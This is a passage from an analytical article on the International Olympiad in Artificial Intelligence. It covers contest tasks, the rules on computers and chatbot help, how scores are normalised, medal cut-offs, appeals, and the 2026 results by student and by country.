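| Mountain | (3, 4) | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Weapon | (7, 24) | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.96 | No |

Greece's rule keeps a hint only if the target is the closest option, so it excludes Fire even though Fire is very similar to volcano.

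The rule still treats every surviving hint alike. Mountain beats its nearest rival by 0.16, while Smoke beats its own by only 0.05, so Mountain is the stronger clue and should perhaps come first. Ranking hints by this margin would also help when no hint for a target passes the test, because the program could send the least bad ones. Singapore's solution scored 92 points, but its code was not yet in the repository, so it is unclear whether Singapore used this method.

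Before submitting, the student needs to check whether a change helps. The real guesser is on the server, so the student can build a stand-in, run it on a few dozen target words and count how often it finds them. The stand-in should use a different model from the one that picked the hints. If both use the same vectors, they will agree almost every time, and the test will show little about how the real guesser will perform.

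After submitting, contestants in 2025 saw a provisional score and the best result anyone had reached so far. A student stuck on a mediocre score could therefore tell that there was a better idea to find. The final score came from separate data, so a version with a slightly higher provisional score was not necessarily the best one.

The vector comparison takes perhaps twenty lines of Python and runs in seconds. The 50-point difference between the first approach and Greece's came from noticing that the small language models could not do the task well and that a simpler method would do it better.

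### What students were expected to know

IOAI bases its tasks on a published syllabus, which it revises between editions. Astana Hub (2026), a local partner of the olympiad, names machine learning, computer vision and language processing as the main areas. For technical preparation, the slides for national organisers add deep learning, reinforcement learning, large language models and *agentic AI*, meaning systems that carry out a job in several steps and can use tools such as a search engine.

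Some of these topics, such as computer vision, are defined by the kind of data they deal with and others by their method, so they overlap. Deep learning, the use of models with many layers of adjustable numbers, works for images, text and much else. Reinforcement learning can be combined with either. A student who prepares for the topics one at a time cannot expect each task to match one of them. Greece's solution to Concepts, for instance, needed mainly school geometry and some idea of what a word vector is, although the task looks like one about large language models.

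Reinforcement learning may have been new to the contest in practice. The libraries (ready-made packages of code) that IOAI expected contestants to use in 2025 covered tables, text and images, and none was specifically for reinforcement learning. In 2026 the delivery robot was among the first things contestants saw. If the organisers did add the topic, announcing it through an at-home task was considerate, because every team had a month to learn about it.

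National olympiads and regional contests have added their own tasks to IOAI's online collection, the Education Hub. IOAI also advised the 2026 teams to contact contestants from the two earlier editions.

The published tasks are probably the best guide to the contest's level. IOAI released the data as well as the problem statements for Beijing, so a student can train a model on the same chicken photographs the contestants used and compare the result with the reference solution.

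### How a problem gets into the contest

Most of the problems come from outside the scientific committee. Four of the six contest tasks in Beijing came from the host country. Teams from Peking University, Shenzhen University and Beihang University wrote one each, and an employee of the company DP Technology wrote the fourth. Alham Aji wrote Concepts, and Kirill Fedyanin wrote Pixel Efficiency.

For 2027 the committee has invited researchers anywhere to submit finished tasks or ideas. A finished practical task consists of a statement and code that loads the data, solves the problem in a simple way and calculates the score. Authors whose complete tasks are chosen receive recognition at the olympiad and an invitation to join the jury. The committee may also use parts of a rougher proposal in a task of its own.

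An open call for tasks makes it harder to keep them secret. Tasks have to be original and new to the contestants, but coaches of national teams are among the people best able to write them, and a coach whose task is accepted would know it months in advance. The call has no rule against coaches submitting tasks. The committee may well deal with this when it chooses tasks, but for now secrecy seems to depend on the coach's honesty.

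The committee calls its first criterion "hammer resistance". A hammer is a general-purpose method that a student can apply without thinking about the problem, such as fine-tuning the largest model available. Concepts met this criterion well, since improving the request and using a larger model still left students below 20 points. Chicken Counting probably met it less well, because fine-tuning is the usual answer there. One regional contest in 2025 avoided this difficulty by making the standard tool the subject of the task. Students had to repair a well-known language model that the organisers had deliberately damaged.

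A good task should also require several insights and reward each of them. The committee has in mind steps like those in Concepts, from 16 to 67 to 92 points. If a task requires only one insight, most contestants score either zero or full marks, and the task does little to separate the students between the weakest and the strongest.

A task should also run in under ten minutes on a T4, a fairly modest GPU, and the solution files should not exceed one gigabyte. At ten minutes a run, a student with two hours for a task could fit in at most twelve runs, back to back. For the 2026 track for AI systems, IOAI set a looser target of under 30 minutes per submission. At 30 minutes a run, a student would have four attempts in two hours.

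The remaining criteria are that a task should teach something useful, rely on enough good data and avoid the standard applications. Poor data is allowed only if dealing with it is the point of the task.

So far the olympiad has been mainly practical. Theory helped students choose a method, but they earned their points with working programs. The committee says it would welcome more theoretical tasks for 2027, which could be pen-and-paper problems, machine-learning problems that require reasoning from first principles, or a mixture. Some countries already include theoretical tasks in their national contests. In Hungary's 2024 contest, for example, two of the ten tasks were theoretical.

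An invented pen-and-paper problem might look like this. A model predicts *y* = *wx*, with a single adjustable number *w*, and the training data are the points (1, 2) and (2, 3). Which *w* makes the sum of the squared errors smallest? The answer is

w = Σxy / Σx² = (1 × 2 + 2 × 3) / (1² + 2²) = 8/5 = 1.6.

The next question is what happens to *w* when the point (0, 5) is added. It stays at 1.6, though many students would expect an error as large as five to change it. When *x* is zero, the prediction is zero whatever *w* is, so the new point adds nothing to either sum. To fit that point, the model would need a second adjustable number that shifts the whole line up or down.

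IOAI does not explain why it wants more questions like this. One plausible reason is that AI coding tools are now good at routine model-building, so a student can produce a working program without understanding much of it. Pen-and-paper tasks would also suit students from the mathematics olympiad and be cheaper to run in countries with few GPUs, but they would leave less time for the experimental work that distinguishes this olympiad from the older ones.

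## Computers, permitted help, scoring and medals

IOAI regulates working conditions closely because, over six hours of experiments, unequal computers would make results depend on equipment as well as skill. For Astana, it set out the conditions in a technical appendix to the contest rules. The slides that IOAI showed national organisers in June 2026 list the appendix's headings, which include the platform, libraries, language models, permitted websites and limits on evaluation. But nearly all the known detail comes from the Beijing rules, in the version dated 3 August 2025, and some of it had probably changed by the following summer.

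### The computers

In Beijing the organisers provided every contestant with an identical laptop. Contestants used a GPU through Bohrium, an online platform where they also read the tasks, submitted solutions and saw scores. They wrote their code in notebooks in the browser. The laptops also had two ordinary code editors, and students could ask to bring a different keyboard.

Each GPU had at least 24 gigabytes of memory, which limits the size of the model a student can train. A common training method uses 16 bytes for each adjustable number in the model: 4 for the number itself, 4 for its latest correction, and 8 for two running averages that keep the corrections steady. A model with a billion adjustable numbers therefore needs 16 gigabytes before the student loads any photographs. That fits on a 24-gigabyte GPU, but it would use all the memory on a T4, the card that IOAI names in its call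 for 2027 tasks. On a T4, the student would have to pick a smaller model or train only part of this one.

The hardware students used in Astana may already have been closer to the T4. The track for AI systems ran on Kaggle, in a submission environment that IOAI described as "analogous to that of the main competition". According to IOAI, code submitted to that track ran on standard Kaggle hardware with one GPU. Kaggle has offered T4s for years. The students may have used Kaggle too, or "analogous" may refer only to how the platform runs and scores a solution.

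It is also unclear how often students could submit. The Beijing rules set no limit. AI systems in Astana were allowed 50 submissions per problem. If students had the same limit, few probably reached it, since with two hours per task they would have had to submit every 2.4 minutes on average.

### Libraries and websites

The long Beijing list of Python libraries included PyTorch, the usual library for training neural networks, but left out TensorFlow and Keras, which are also popular. Students who had learned on those had to switch before August.

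In IOAI's *Second version of the Contest Rules is here* (2025), the scientific committee said it had left out libraries that do too much of the work. Some search for the best training settings, such as how much to change the model's adjustable numbers at each step. Others, known as AutoML, try many kinds of model and keep the best. The committee considered such tools better suited to Kaggle-style competitions. It also wanted to avoid libraries that hide the details of building a neural network, although PyTorch Lightning, which hides much of the training process, was on the list in August.

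The ban on search tools probably made less difference than it seems. A loop that tries ten settings and keeps the best takes about a dozen lines of Python, and students in Beijing had a chatbot to help write it. The ban did prevent a more efficient search that takes some skill to program.

Astana's list of packages was probably longer than Beijing's. IOAI told national organisers in May that it had added audio models to the 2026 syllabus, and Beijing's list had no package made specifically for sound.

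Contestants in Beijing could open only a handful of websites. Most were the official pages of Python and its main libraries. The others were a translation site, the Python package catalogue PyPI, and Hugging Face, where developers share models and data. Contestants could not log in or post questions.

An earlier version of the rules allowed GitHub, where programmers store and share code, and the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. IOAI removed both in May 2025 because it worried that students could easily bring code from the at-home round into the hall by storing it online. The committee also turned down a request for arXiv, where researchers post papers, because some papers contain code and nobody would have time to read them properly.

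These changes made copying harder but left gaps. Anyone can put a public page on Hugging Face or PyPI, and reading it requires no login, so a student who had uploaded notes in July could in principle have opened them in the hall. The main safeguard was that the organisers watched and recorded the laptop screens during the contest. For 2026, the June slides mention a proctoring app called LateranAI next to the name of a former contestant from Singapore, which suggests that IOAI used it in Astana or at least considered it.

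The Beijing rules also describe the contestants' computers as disconnected from the internet, which is hard to reconcile with a list of permitted websites. IOAI probably meant that students could read the permitted pages but not download anything. It said explicitly that they could not download trained models and had to use those that came with the installed packages. The organisers must therefore have supplied the small language models for Concepts, the word-guessing task.

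A contestant whose screen froze during a six-hour session in Beijing raised a coloured card for technical help and had to request extra time immediately. The committee decided on the request before the session ended, and any extra time began as soon as the other contestants stopped.

### Translating the tasks in secret

The committee writes the tasks in English, which many contestants struggle to read. The adult leaders of the national teams therefore see the tasks a few hours early and translate them for their students.

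In Beijing, the leaders had three hours to translate the English text. Each worked on a laptop from the host, with no internet access except to a translation website. For languages the website did not cover, the organisers had prepared drafts with GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, and the leaders corrected them. Leaders who shared a language could work together. In the contest, students had the English version on screen and all the translations on paper.

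This gives many leaders a conflict of interest, because they have coached the students taking the contest. A translator could easily slip in a hint by replacing a vague English word with a precise technical one. IOAI forbade this and promised to publish every translation afterwards so that rival teams could look for hints and report them. This check works well for Spanish, which dozens of people at the olympiad can read, but less well for a language that only one delegation speaks.

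The leaders also signed a promise of confidentiality and gave up their phones and computers for the session. Students could use their own devices until the contest began. According to the IOAI rules for Beijing, the leaders' quarantine ended with the translation session, so a leader who finished early might have been able to contact a student who still had a phone. Astana's longer quarantine prevented this by lasting into the contest. Translators also had an extra hour.

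### Help from a language model

Contestants in Beijing could ask a chatbot for help. In May 2025, IOAI announced that the contest platform would include ChatGPT 4o, which students could use to improve their code, find bugs and ask questions. By August, IOAI had switched to GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and weaker model. The rules do not explain the change, but a smaller model is cheaper to run for 300 students at once and gives them less help with the solutions.

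IOAI also limited each query to 4,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. That is roughly 3,000 words of English, though code takes more tokens for the same length of text. A student could paste in a faulty function and its error message, but not a long notebook. Students could not use any other chatbot or coding assistant, and their programs could not call a language model over the internet unless the task allowed it.

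It is unclear which language model, if any, students could use in Astana. The 2026 appendix has a separate heading for language models, but that heading could cover either a permission or a ban. If IOAI kept the Beijing rule, students could use a model that was already two years old.

In May 2025, the committee explained why it had chosen a fairly weak model. It had excluded DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that works through a problem step by step before answering, and anything more advanced, because it considered them "too powerful for the educational objectives" of the olympiad.

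One argument for allowing help is that finding a bug takes patience more than any understanding of machine learning. A program that crashes because two tables have different shapes can easily take half an hour to fix, a quarter of the time available for a task. Students could not use Stack Overflow, so the chatbot was also the only place to look up an obscure error message. Students who had taught themselves to program probably gained the most from this help, because they had not spent months with a coach who knew the common mistakes.

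People who build models for a living use AI tools every day, so a contest without these tools would be a little unrealistic. The contestants' oath in Beijing included a promise of "collaborating ethically with AI".

However, a chatbot that can find any bug can often do the rest of the task too, as IOAI assumed when it set up its track for AI systems. A student could hand it the whole task. Scores would then mostly reflect the model, which is the same for everyone, and any remaining differences would depend on how well each student instructed it.

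Contestants don't get equal help even if they all use the same model. Most language models work better in English than in languages such as Kyrgyz, and a teenager who has used a paid chatbot every day for a year knows how to get more out of the model.

Other olympiads avoid these problems by banning AI. The Australian Maths Trust's *2026 AIO Coordinator Instruction Sheet* (2026) requires supervisors at the Australian Informatics Olympiad to make sure that students use no AI tools, including those built into their code editors. Supervisors also may not explain why a student's code is crashing, which the chatbot in Beijing was there to do. But informatics contests mainly test whether students can write a correct program. In the AI olympiad, much of the code is routine and the choice of method matters more, so there is a stronger case for allowing some help.

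IOAI's compromise works only if there is a model that can help students fix bugs but is bad at coming up with ideas. Even GPT-4o-mini might well have suggested the decisive idea in Concepts, comparing word vectors, to a student who asked for other ways to measure how closely two words are related. Small models also keep improving, so a model that is weak enough for one olympiad may be too strong for a later one, unless IOAI deliberately keeps an old one running.

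The committee wants problems that resist "hammers", or all-purpose methods, and a strong chatbot is now such a method. The committee could test each proposed task on the permitted chatbot and reject any that the chatbot solves.

### From a raw result to points

Tasks use different measures of success, so the organisers cannot simply add the results together. In Beijing, IOAI converted each result to a *normalised score*, which usually lies between 0 and 100:

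normalised score = (result − baseline) / (maximum − baseline) × 100

The *result* is what the student's solution achieves on the task's own measure, such as accuracy. The *baseline* is what the organisers' simple working solution achieves. The *maximum* is the larger of two numbers:

- 0.9 times the result of a nearly optimal solution by the scientific committee
- the best result that any contestant achieved

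Suppose the baseline has an accuracy of 0.60, the committee's solution 0.95 and the best contestant 0.90. Nine-tenths of 0.95 is 0.855, which is less than 0.90, so the best contestant sets the maximum. A student with an accuracy of 0.81 then gets

(0.81 − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.60) × 100 = 0.21 / 0.30 × 100 = 70 points.

The model is right 81% of the time, but the baseline is already right 60% of the time, and the student earns points only for the improvement. In IOAI's own example, which uses the same three reference values, a student whose model scores 85% gets 83.33 points.

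The table shows what happens to the student at 0.81 if the best contestant does worse or better than 0.90.

| Best contestant's accuracy | Maximum | Points for 0.81 | Points for the best contestant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.82 | 0.855 | 82.35 | 86.27 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 70.00 | 100.00 |
| 0.96 | 0.96 | 58.33 | 100.00 |

In the top row, no contestant comes close enough to the committee's solution to earn full marks. The committee presumably included the factor of 0.9 because it had weeks to work on its solution and the students had hours. In the other two rows, the best contestant gets 100 points and everyone else's score depends on that contestant's result.

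This can change the students' overall order, but not their order on the task. In an invented example, two students attempt two tasks, and the points for the second task are already normalised.

| | Accuracy on first task | Points on second task | Total if the best accuracy is 0.90 | Total if the best accuracy is 0.96 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student A | 0.81 | 40 | 110.00 | 98.33 |
| Student B | 0.72 | 67 | 107.00 | 100.33 |

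A is ahead of B until a third contestant reaches 0.96 on the first task. B then overtakes A, although neither of their results has changed. An outstanding result on a task widens the scale and brings everyone else's scores closer together, so that task counts for less in ranking the others. Near a medal cut-off, this could decide who gets a medal.

A fixed maximum would prevent such reversals, but the committee would have to guess how well the best student would do. If it guessed too low, several students with different results would all get 100.

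A strong baseline can also make a small gain worth many points. If the baseline is 0.90 and the committee's solution again reaches 0.95, then 0.9 times the committee's result is 0.855, which is below the baseline. The best contestant will then set the maximum even with a tiny improvement. If nobody gets beyond 0.91, a gain of one percentage point is worth 100 points, and on a few hundred test photographs a gain that small could easily be luck. The organisers can avoid this by supplying a weaker baseline or choosing a measure that leaves more room for improvement.

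A result below the baseline gives a negative number, so a student at 0.57 in the first example would get −10. IOAI's scoring rules do not mention a lower limit, but the organisers presumably count such results as zero. Students can avoid a negative result by submitting the baseline solution, which they usually receive with the task.

The formula also assumes that higher results are better. If a task measured average error, the organisers would first have to convert the error into a measure that rises as the solution improves, because nine-tenths of the committee's error would be a better result than the committee's own.

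Each task is worth at most 100 points, even if it has several parts, so the maximum total for the six tasks in Beijing was 600. Totals from different years are not directly comparable, because scores depend partly on how good that year's best students were.

### Why the test answers stay hidden

In Beijing, students saw provisional scores based on the *validation data*, while their final scores came from separate, hidden test data. The provisional ranking was public, but contestants could not see it in the hall.

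Without separate test data, a student could gain points by submitting often enough. Suppose the validation data consist of 500 photographs, and a student has 50 versions of a model that are all equally good and would each be right 80% of the time in the long run. On any 500 photographs, some versions will be luckier than others. The standard deviation of the measured accuracy is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018,

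or 1.8 percentage points. If the versions made their mistakes independently, the best of the 50 would typically be about 2.25 standard deviations above the average and show an accuracy of 84%. On the scale from the first example, with a baseline of 0.60 and a maximum of 0.90, those four percentage points would be worth 13 points.

On new photographs, that version would again be right about 80% of the time, and the 13 points would disappear. This is a mild case of *overfitting*, or adapting a solution to the quirks of one set of data. In practice the gain would be smaller, because versions of the same model tend to get the same photographs wrong.

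A careful student sets aside part of the training data to compare versions with nearly equal provisional scores, since the hidden test data do not help with that choice. If one version does better on both the provisional test and the set-aside data, the difference is less likely to be luck.

### Who gets a medal

In Beijing, IOAI set the medal cut-offs by rank:

- Gold goes to at least the top twelfth of contestants.
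- Gold and silver together go to at least the top quarter.
- All three medals together go to at least the top half.

Gold goes to the top twelfth of the ranking, silver to the next two-twelfths and bronze to the next three-twelfths. This 1:2:3 ratio is usual at science olympiads.

The IOAI rules for 2026 also contain criteria for medals. If these were the same as in Beijing, the number of medals in Astana depended on how many students competed, and the sources disagree about that. The table gives the medal counts for three of the published student totals, assuming no ties at the cut-offs.

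| Contestants | Gold | Silver | Bronze | All medals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 440 | 37 | 73 | 110 | 220 |
| 466 | 39 | 78 | 116 | 233 |
| 473 | 40 | 79 | 118 | 237 |

A twelfth of 466 contestants is 38.8, so "at least" a twelfth means 39 or more. The 39th-best total would be the cut-off for gold, the 117th for silver and the 233rd for bronze. A tie at a cut-off adds medals, because everyone with that score gets one.

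The number of medals in Astana may be nearer the top row of the table. In Beijing, the count of contestants included only students who took part in at least one day of the Individual Contest. Contestants in GAITE, the simpler contest for newer countries, had their own ranking and awards. If the figure of 466 includes GAITE contestants, there were fewer medals than the middle row shows. For example, excluding 30 GAITE contestants would leave 436 students and reduce the total to 218 medals.

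Returning delegations reported only their own results. TÜBİTAK, for example, announced three silver medals for Türkiye but gave neither the total number of silvers awarded nor the score needed for one. The medal totals and cut-off scores for Astana are therefore unclear, and the figures in the table remain estimates.

Students without a medal can still receive an honourable mention, as two from Cyprus did in Astana. Under the Beijing rules, a student qualified if, on at least one of the two days, fewer than half of the contestants did better. For example, a student who came 150th of 466 on the first day and 400th on the second would qualify for a mention if their total was too low for bronze.

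The number of mentions therefore depends on how much the ranking changes between the two days. If every student placed the same on both days, there would be no mentions, because the top half of each day would already have medals. Students who prepared thoroughly for the at-home themes and little else are the most likely to place much higher on one day than the other.

The three students with the highest totals receive trophies as well as their medals.

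### Appeals

After the contest in Beijing, each leader received a paper copy of their own students' raw and normalised test scores. IOAI recommended that teams not share these scores with one another until the closing ceremony. Leaders could appeal a score they thought was wrong, but students could not.

IOAI's *Appeals* describes the 2025 procedure. Leaders could appeal as soon as a contest day ended, and the deadline for both days was 11:00 on 7 August. The International Jury, which works under the scientific committee, reviewed each case and could ask to meet the leader and the student. It then reported its decisions to the General Assembly.

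If a successful appeal corrects the best result on a task, the maximum may change, which would also change everyone else's normalised score. A student who did not appeal could in theory lose a medal this way. Appealing is also risky for the student who does it, because IOAI warned that the jury could lower a score as well as raise it.

In Astana the jury had 25 hours between the end of the second contest day and the awards ceremony for scoring, appeals and the final medal list. IOAI could deal with some problems earlier, because teams had until 17 July to report faults in the at-home round's translations, platform and results.

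## Who won, and what the country ranking shows

Artem Gorokhov, a tenth-grader from St Petersburg, had the highest total score in the Individual Contest. Dauzhan Beketov of Kazakhstan came second and Shao Zixi of China third. Russia won the most golds with seven, followed by China with five and Poland with four.

### The individual podium

Gorokhov is one of two Russian contestants who were not in their final year of school, so he could defend his title in Singapore in 2027 if he makes the team again. Beketov, from Lyceum No. 165 in Almaty, is the first student from Kazakhstan to finish in the top three, according to DKNews.kz's *Kazakhstan Wins Eight Medals at IOAI 2026, Ranks 6th Overall*. Shao and Fan Tingxuan, one of China's three silver medallists, both attend Nanjing Foreign Language School. Fan told Ziniu News about first encountering AI in ninth grade, a few years before winning the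 medal.

None of the announcements gives the winners' scores, so Gorokhov's margin of victory is unclear. The 2025 rules committed IOAI to publishing each year's scoreboard on its website, and the one for Astana would show the margin.

The ranking depends on six tasks, which the AI Alliance describes briefly. The first day's tasks involved audio, controlling robots in a virtual environment, and searching for words by meaning. The last two continue the delivery robot and the animal-guessing game from the at-home round, so the third practice task was presumably about sound. On the second day, students had to fool a computer-vision model by making hidden changes to its input (an *adversarial attack*), detect text written by a language model, and generate versions of the olympiad's logo. Only one or two of the six tasks resemble the image tasks that filled the second day in Beijing, so a student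 could be much better suited to one year's contest than the other.

### 220 medals

AlphaGalileo reports that IOAI awarded 37 golds, 73 silvers and 110 bronzes. These match the numbers the Beijing cut-offs give for 440 contestants. Without ties, those cut-offs give a total of 220 medals only for 439 or 440 contestants.

This helps explain why the attendance figures conflict. Singapore's Ministry of Education reported 440 participants, which is very probably the number of students who competed for medals rather than an old registration count. The larger totals include about 26 more people, who may have been in GAITE or may never have turned up.

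### The leading countries

The announcements from Astana don't include a complete medal table, but reports from individual countries fill in most of the top places. Romania's result comes from *Romania comes in fourth at International Olympiad in AI with 8 medals* (Dumitrescu, 2026), Iran's from *Iran wins four medals at 2026 International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence* (PressTV, 2026), Poland's from Polskie Radio, Saudi Arabia's from the news site Ajel, and Belarus's from *Flawless debut* (Belarus's Ministry of Education, 2026). A question mark means the figure is unclear.

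| Place by golds | Country | Contestants | Gold | Silver | Bronze | Total | Gold-silver-bronze in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Russia | 8 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 6-1-1 |
| 2 | China | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 0-4-3 |
| 3 | Poland | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 3-3-1 |
| 4 | Romania | 8 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 1-4-3 |
| 5 | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| 6 | Kazakhstan | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 3-1-3 |
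| ? | Singapore | 7 or 8 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 2-5-0 |
| ? | Iran | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0-2-2 |
| ? | Türkiye | ? | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0-3-1 |
| ? | Philippines | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Did not compete |
| ? | Saudi Arabia | ? | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0-0-4 |
| ? | Belarus | ? | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Did not compete |
| ? | Cyprus | At least 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | Did not compete |
| ? | Vietnam | 8 | ? | ? | ? | 7 | 3-1-3 |

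The fifth country's result must lie between Romania's and Kazakhstan's. It won either three golds, with fewer silvers or bronzes than Romania, or two golds and at least three silvers. Vietnam could be that country, and so could India, which won three golds in Beijing.

The 37 golds were also widely spread. The seven countries in the table with known golds won 23 of them. If the fifth-placed country won two or three, that leaves 11 or 12 for countries below Kazakhstan, none of which can have won more than two. At least six of those countries must then have won gold, for a total of at least 14 countries, compared with ten in Beijing.

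### Does IOAI rank countries?

IOAI awards no national title or prize to the country with the most medals, at least under the 2025 rules. Medals go to students, and trophies go to the three best students and the three best teams in the robotics contest.

IOAI does add up results by country. Its online collection for Beijing links to "official medal tables and country results", so the counts may well be official even though the title is not. DKNews.kz calls Kazakhstan's sixth place unofficial, while the AI Alliance calls Russia the "overall champion" without that qualification.

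Even in a simple ranking by golds, a country's place can depend on how ties are handled. After the Beijing olympiad, Astana Hub placed Kazakhstan joint second because it was one of four countries with three golds. If silvers break the tie, Poland is second, India is third, and Kazakhstan and Vietnam share fourth.

### Three wins in a row for Russia?

The AI Alliance says that Russia has won all three olympiads. This claim is straightforward for 2026 and fairly straightforward for 2025, when Russia won six golds in Beijing, twice as many as any other country.

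Russia won the most golds in Beijing because nearly all its students were very good, but none of them placed in the individual top three. NTU Singapore reports that Kieran Chai and Wang Jiayu of Singapore came second and third. Do IT in Poland's *Polish Students Dominate International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says first place went to Poland, apparently to Krzysztof Rojek. Poland also took first and third place in the team contest.

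The claim for 2024 is harder to check. Students in Burgas competed only as teams. They built models in the scientific round and made the cover and video for a pop song in the practical round. IOAI switched to individual contests the following year, partly to reflect students' abilities more accurately.

IOAI's *2024 Results & awards* lists no team called Russia, but the Russian team must be the one listed as "Letovo", the name of a Moscow school. HSE University says that the Russian team won gold in the scientific round and silver in the practical one, and came first in the two combined. Letovo won the scientific round and is the only team on IOAI's lists with that pair of medals.

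The table lists in order the three teams that received IOAI's special awards for exceptional performance, and also shows the winner of the practical round. The last column is the sum of the two scores.

| Team | Scientific round | Practical round, jury score | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letovo | 99.04 (1st) | 54.63 (10th) | 153.68 |
| Poland 1 | 75.93 (2nd) | 60.30 (2nd) | 136.23 |
| Hungary 1 | 62.93 (6th) | 53.15 (6th) | 116.08 |
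| Bulgaria 1 | 40.66 (21st) | 59.21 (1st) | 99.86 |

IOAI doesn't explain how it chose the special awards, but adding the scores puts those three teams in the same order. Letovo's first place comes entirely from the scientific round, which it won by 23 points. It was tenth in the practical round. Places in that round seem to follow a vote among the teams, since Letovo would have been seventh on the jury's scores alone.

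Other ways of combining the rounds favour Poland. Its first team came second in both rounds, so its places add up to 4, compared with 11 for Letovo. Poland also won two golds to Russia's one. The gold count that makes Russia champion in 2025 and 2026 would have put both Poland and Singapore ahead of it in 2024, although they had two teams each and Russia seems to have had only one.

"Third year in a row" is therefore true only if the measure changes after the first year. It still describes Russia's strength reasonably well, because no other team came close to Letovo in the scientific round. That round is the forerunner of today's Individual Contest, whereas the practical round tested something else.

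Polskie Radio also lists one gold and three silver medals that Poles won individually in Riyadh in 2024. Those must come from a different competition, because IOAI gave medals only to teams that year.

### Russia's name and flag

IOAI's 2024 results list the Russian team under the name of a school, Letovo, without explanation. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, several older olympiads excluded Russian national teams or let their members compete only as individuals. The team may have used the school's name so that it could take part without representing Russia.

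By 2025 the results by country listed Russia under its own name. The AI Alliance calls the students in Astana the Russian national team, and news reports from Kazakhstan identify Gorokhov as Russian. Shao told Ziniu News about being wrapped in the Chinese flag while standing among the top three, so national flags were allowed on the stage. The Alliance does not mention a flag, and it remains unclear whether Gorokhov had one.

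### Other ways to count

Ranking by golds ignores most of the results. Türkiye, with three silvers, ranks below any country with a single gold, even if that country's other students won nothing. The next table covers seven countries whose medals and number of contestants are both known. The last column shows points per contestant, with three points for a gold, two for a silver and one for a bronze.

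| Country | Golds | All medals | Medals per contestant | Share with silver or gold | Points per contestant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russia | 7 | 8 | 1.00 | 88% | 2.75 |
| China | 5 | 8 | 1.00 | 100% | 2.63 |
| Poland | 4 | 8 | 1.00 | 100% | 2.50 |
| Romania | 3 | 8 | 1.00 | 63% | 2.00 |
| Kazakhstan | 2 | 8 | 1.00 | 50% | 1.75 |
| Iran | 1 | 4 | 1.00 | 75% | 2.00 |
| Philippines | 0 | 4 | 1.00 | 25% | 1.25 |

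Five countries tie for first place by total medals, because no country may send more than eight students. Ranking by medals per contestant adds Iran and the Philippines to the tie, so either measure does little to distinguish the top countries.

China and Poland rank ahead of Russia by share of students with at least a silver, as Russia's eighth student won bronze. The top three by points are the same as by gold medals but much closer together, with Russia on 22 points, China on 21 and Poland on 20. Iran also ties with Romania and moves ahead of Kazakhstan when countries are ranked by points.

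Comparing Iran's four students fairly with Kazakhstan's eight is hard. Doubling Iran's medals gives 2-4-2, which beats Kazakhstan's 2-2-4, but a country normally sends its best students, so Iran's next four would probably have done worse. Kazakhstan's best four students won two golds and two silvers, which beats Iran's result, but it is unfair to Iran to pick those four after seeing how they did. The two teams were probably of similar strength.

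Small teams are also more likely to reach a perfect record by luck. Half of all contestants win a medal, so four average students have a 1 in 16 chance of all winning one, compared with 1 in 256 for eight. About 70 countries sent a single team to Astana, and if all those teams had been average, four or five would have had a perfect record.

The Philippines' team leader, Martin Gomez, told AlphaGalileo that the team's 100% medal rate "proves" his country can compete at the highest level. Four medals on a debut is a very good result, especially for a country whose students needed IOAI's financial help to attend. But the team's best student, Theo Lorenzo Bustamante, came 80th, and gold went to about the first 37, so the Philippines was still some way from the top.

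A ranking by total points would use more of the evidence, because it would include students who just missed a medal. Beijing had such a ranking. The Caspian Post's *Kyrgyz Schoolboy Wins Bronze at International AI Olympiad in China* reports that Kyrgyzstan's four students scored a total of 537 points and came 45th of 73 teams. Their average was 134 out of a possible 600. The team's single bronze gives little information about the other three students, but the points ranking includes their scores and puts the team in the lower half.

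### What changed after Beijing

China improved the most. Its two teams in Burgas won only silver, and as host in 2025 it won four silvers and three bronzes. In Astana it won five golds, its first, and all eight students finished in the top quarter, compared with only half of the 2025 team. The improvement was therefore not limited to a few students moving from silver to gold.

Singapore won seven medals in both Beijing and Astana. Its Beijing medals were two golds and five silvers, as Singapore's Ministry of Education (2025) reported, but three of its Astana medals were bronze. Kazakhstan won one more medal than in Beijing but one fewer gold.

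Part of the improvement elsewhere may come from the larger field, which raised the number of golds from 24 in Beijing to 37 in Astana. A student ranked 30th would have missed gold in 2025 but won it in 2026. If the additional contestants were mostly weaker, established countries could win more medals without improving. Only Russia and Romania won eight medals in Beijing, while at least five countries did in Astana.

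Some newcomers did well, however. The Philippines, Belarus and Cyprus, which had not competed in Beijing, won ten medals between them. AlphaGalileo also reports that 11 of 18 debuting countries won at least one silver. The olympiad grew from 61 countries to 108 in a year, so 18 seems too few debuts and may be the number of new countries that won any medal.

The cleanest comparison between the two years comes from four Kazakh students who won medals in both.

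| Student | Beijing, 2025 | Astana, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dauzhan Beketov | Bronze | Gold, second overall |
| Sultanbi Isatai | Gold | Gold |
| Abu Kanabek | Gold | Silver |
| Zhanibek Kassymkhan | Gold | Bronze |

Three of the four won a medal of a different colour the second time. Beketov went from bronze in Beijing, where he finished somewhere between 72nd and 142nd of 284, to gold, finishing second of about 440. Kassymkhan went from gold, in the top twelfth of the field, to bronze, in the second quarter. Teenagers can improve a lot in a year, and others may have had less time to train, but different tasks and luck probably explain some of these changes. Since the same student's result can change this much, a country's result can too.

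### How much the ranking can show

Russia's lead over China in Astana is weak evidence that it had the better team, because luck could also produce a lead that large. Together, the two teams won 12 golds with 16 students, or 75%. If the teams were equally strong and each student independently had a 75% chance of gold, one team would still finish at least two golds ahead of the other about 38% of the time.

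The real uncertainty is probably larger, because teammates' results are not independent. Teammates have the same coaches and have practised the same kinds of problem, so a task that suits their preparation helps several of them at once.

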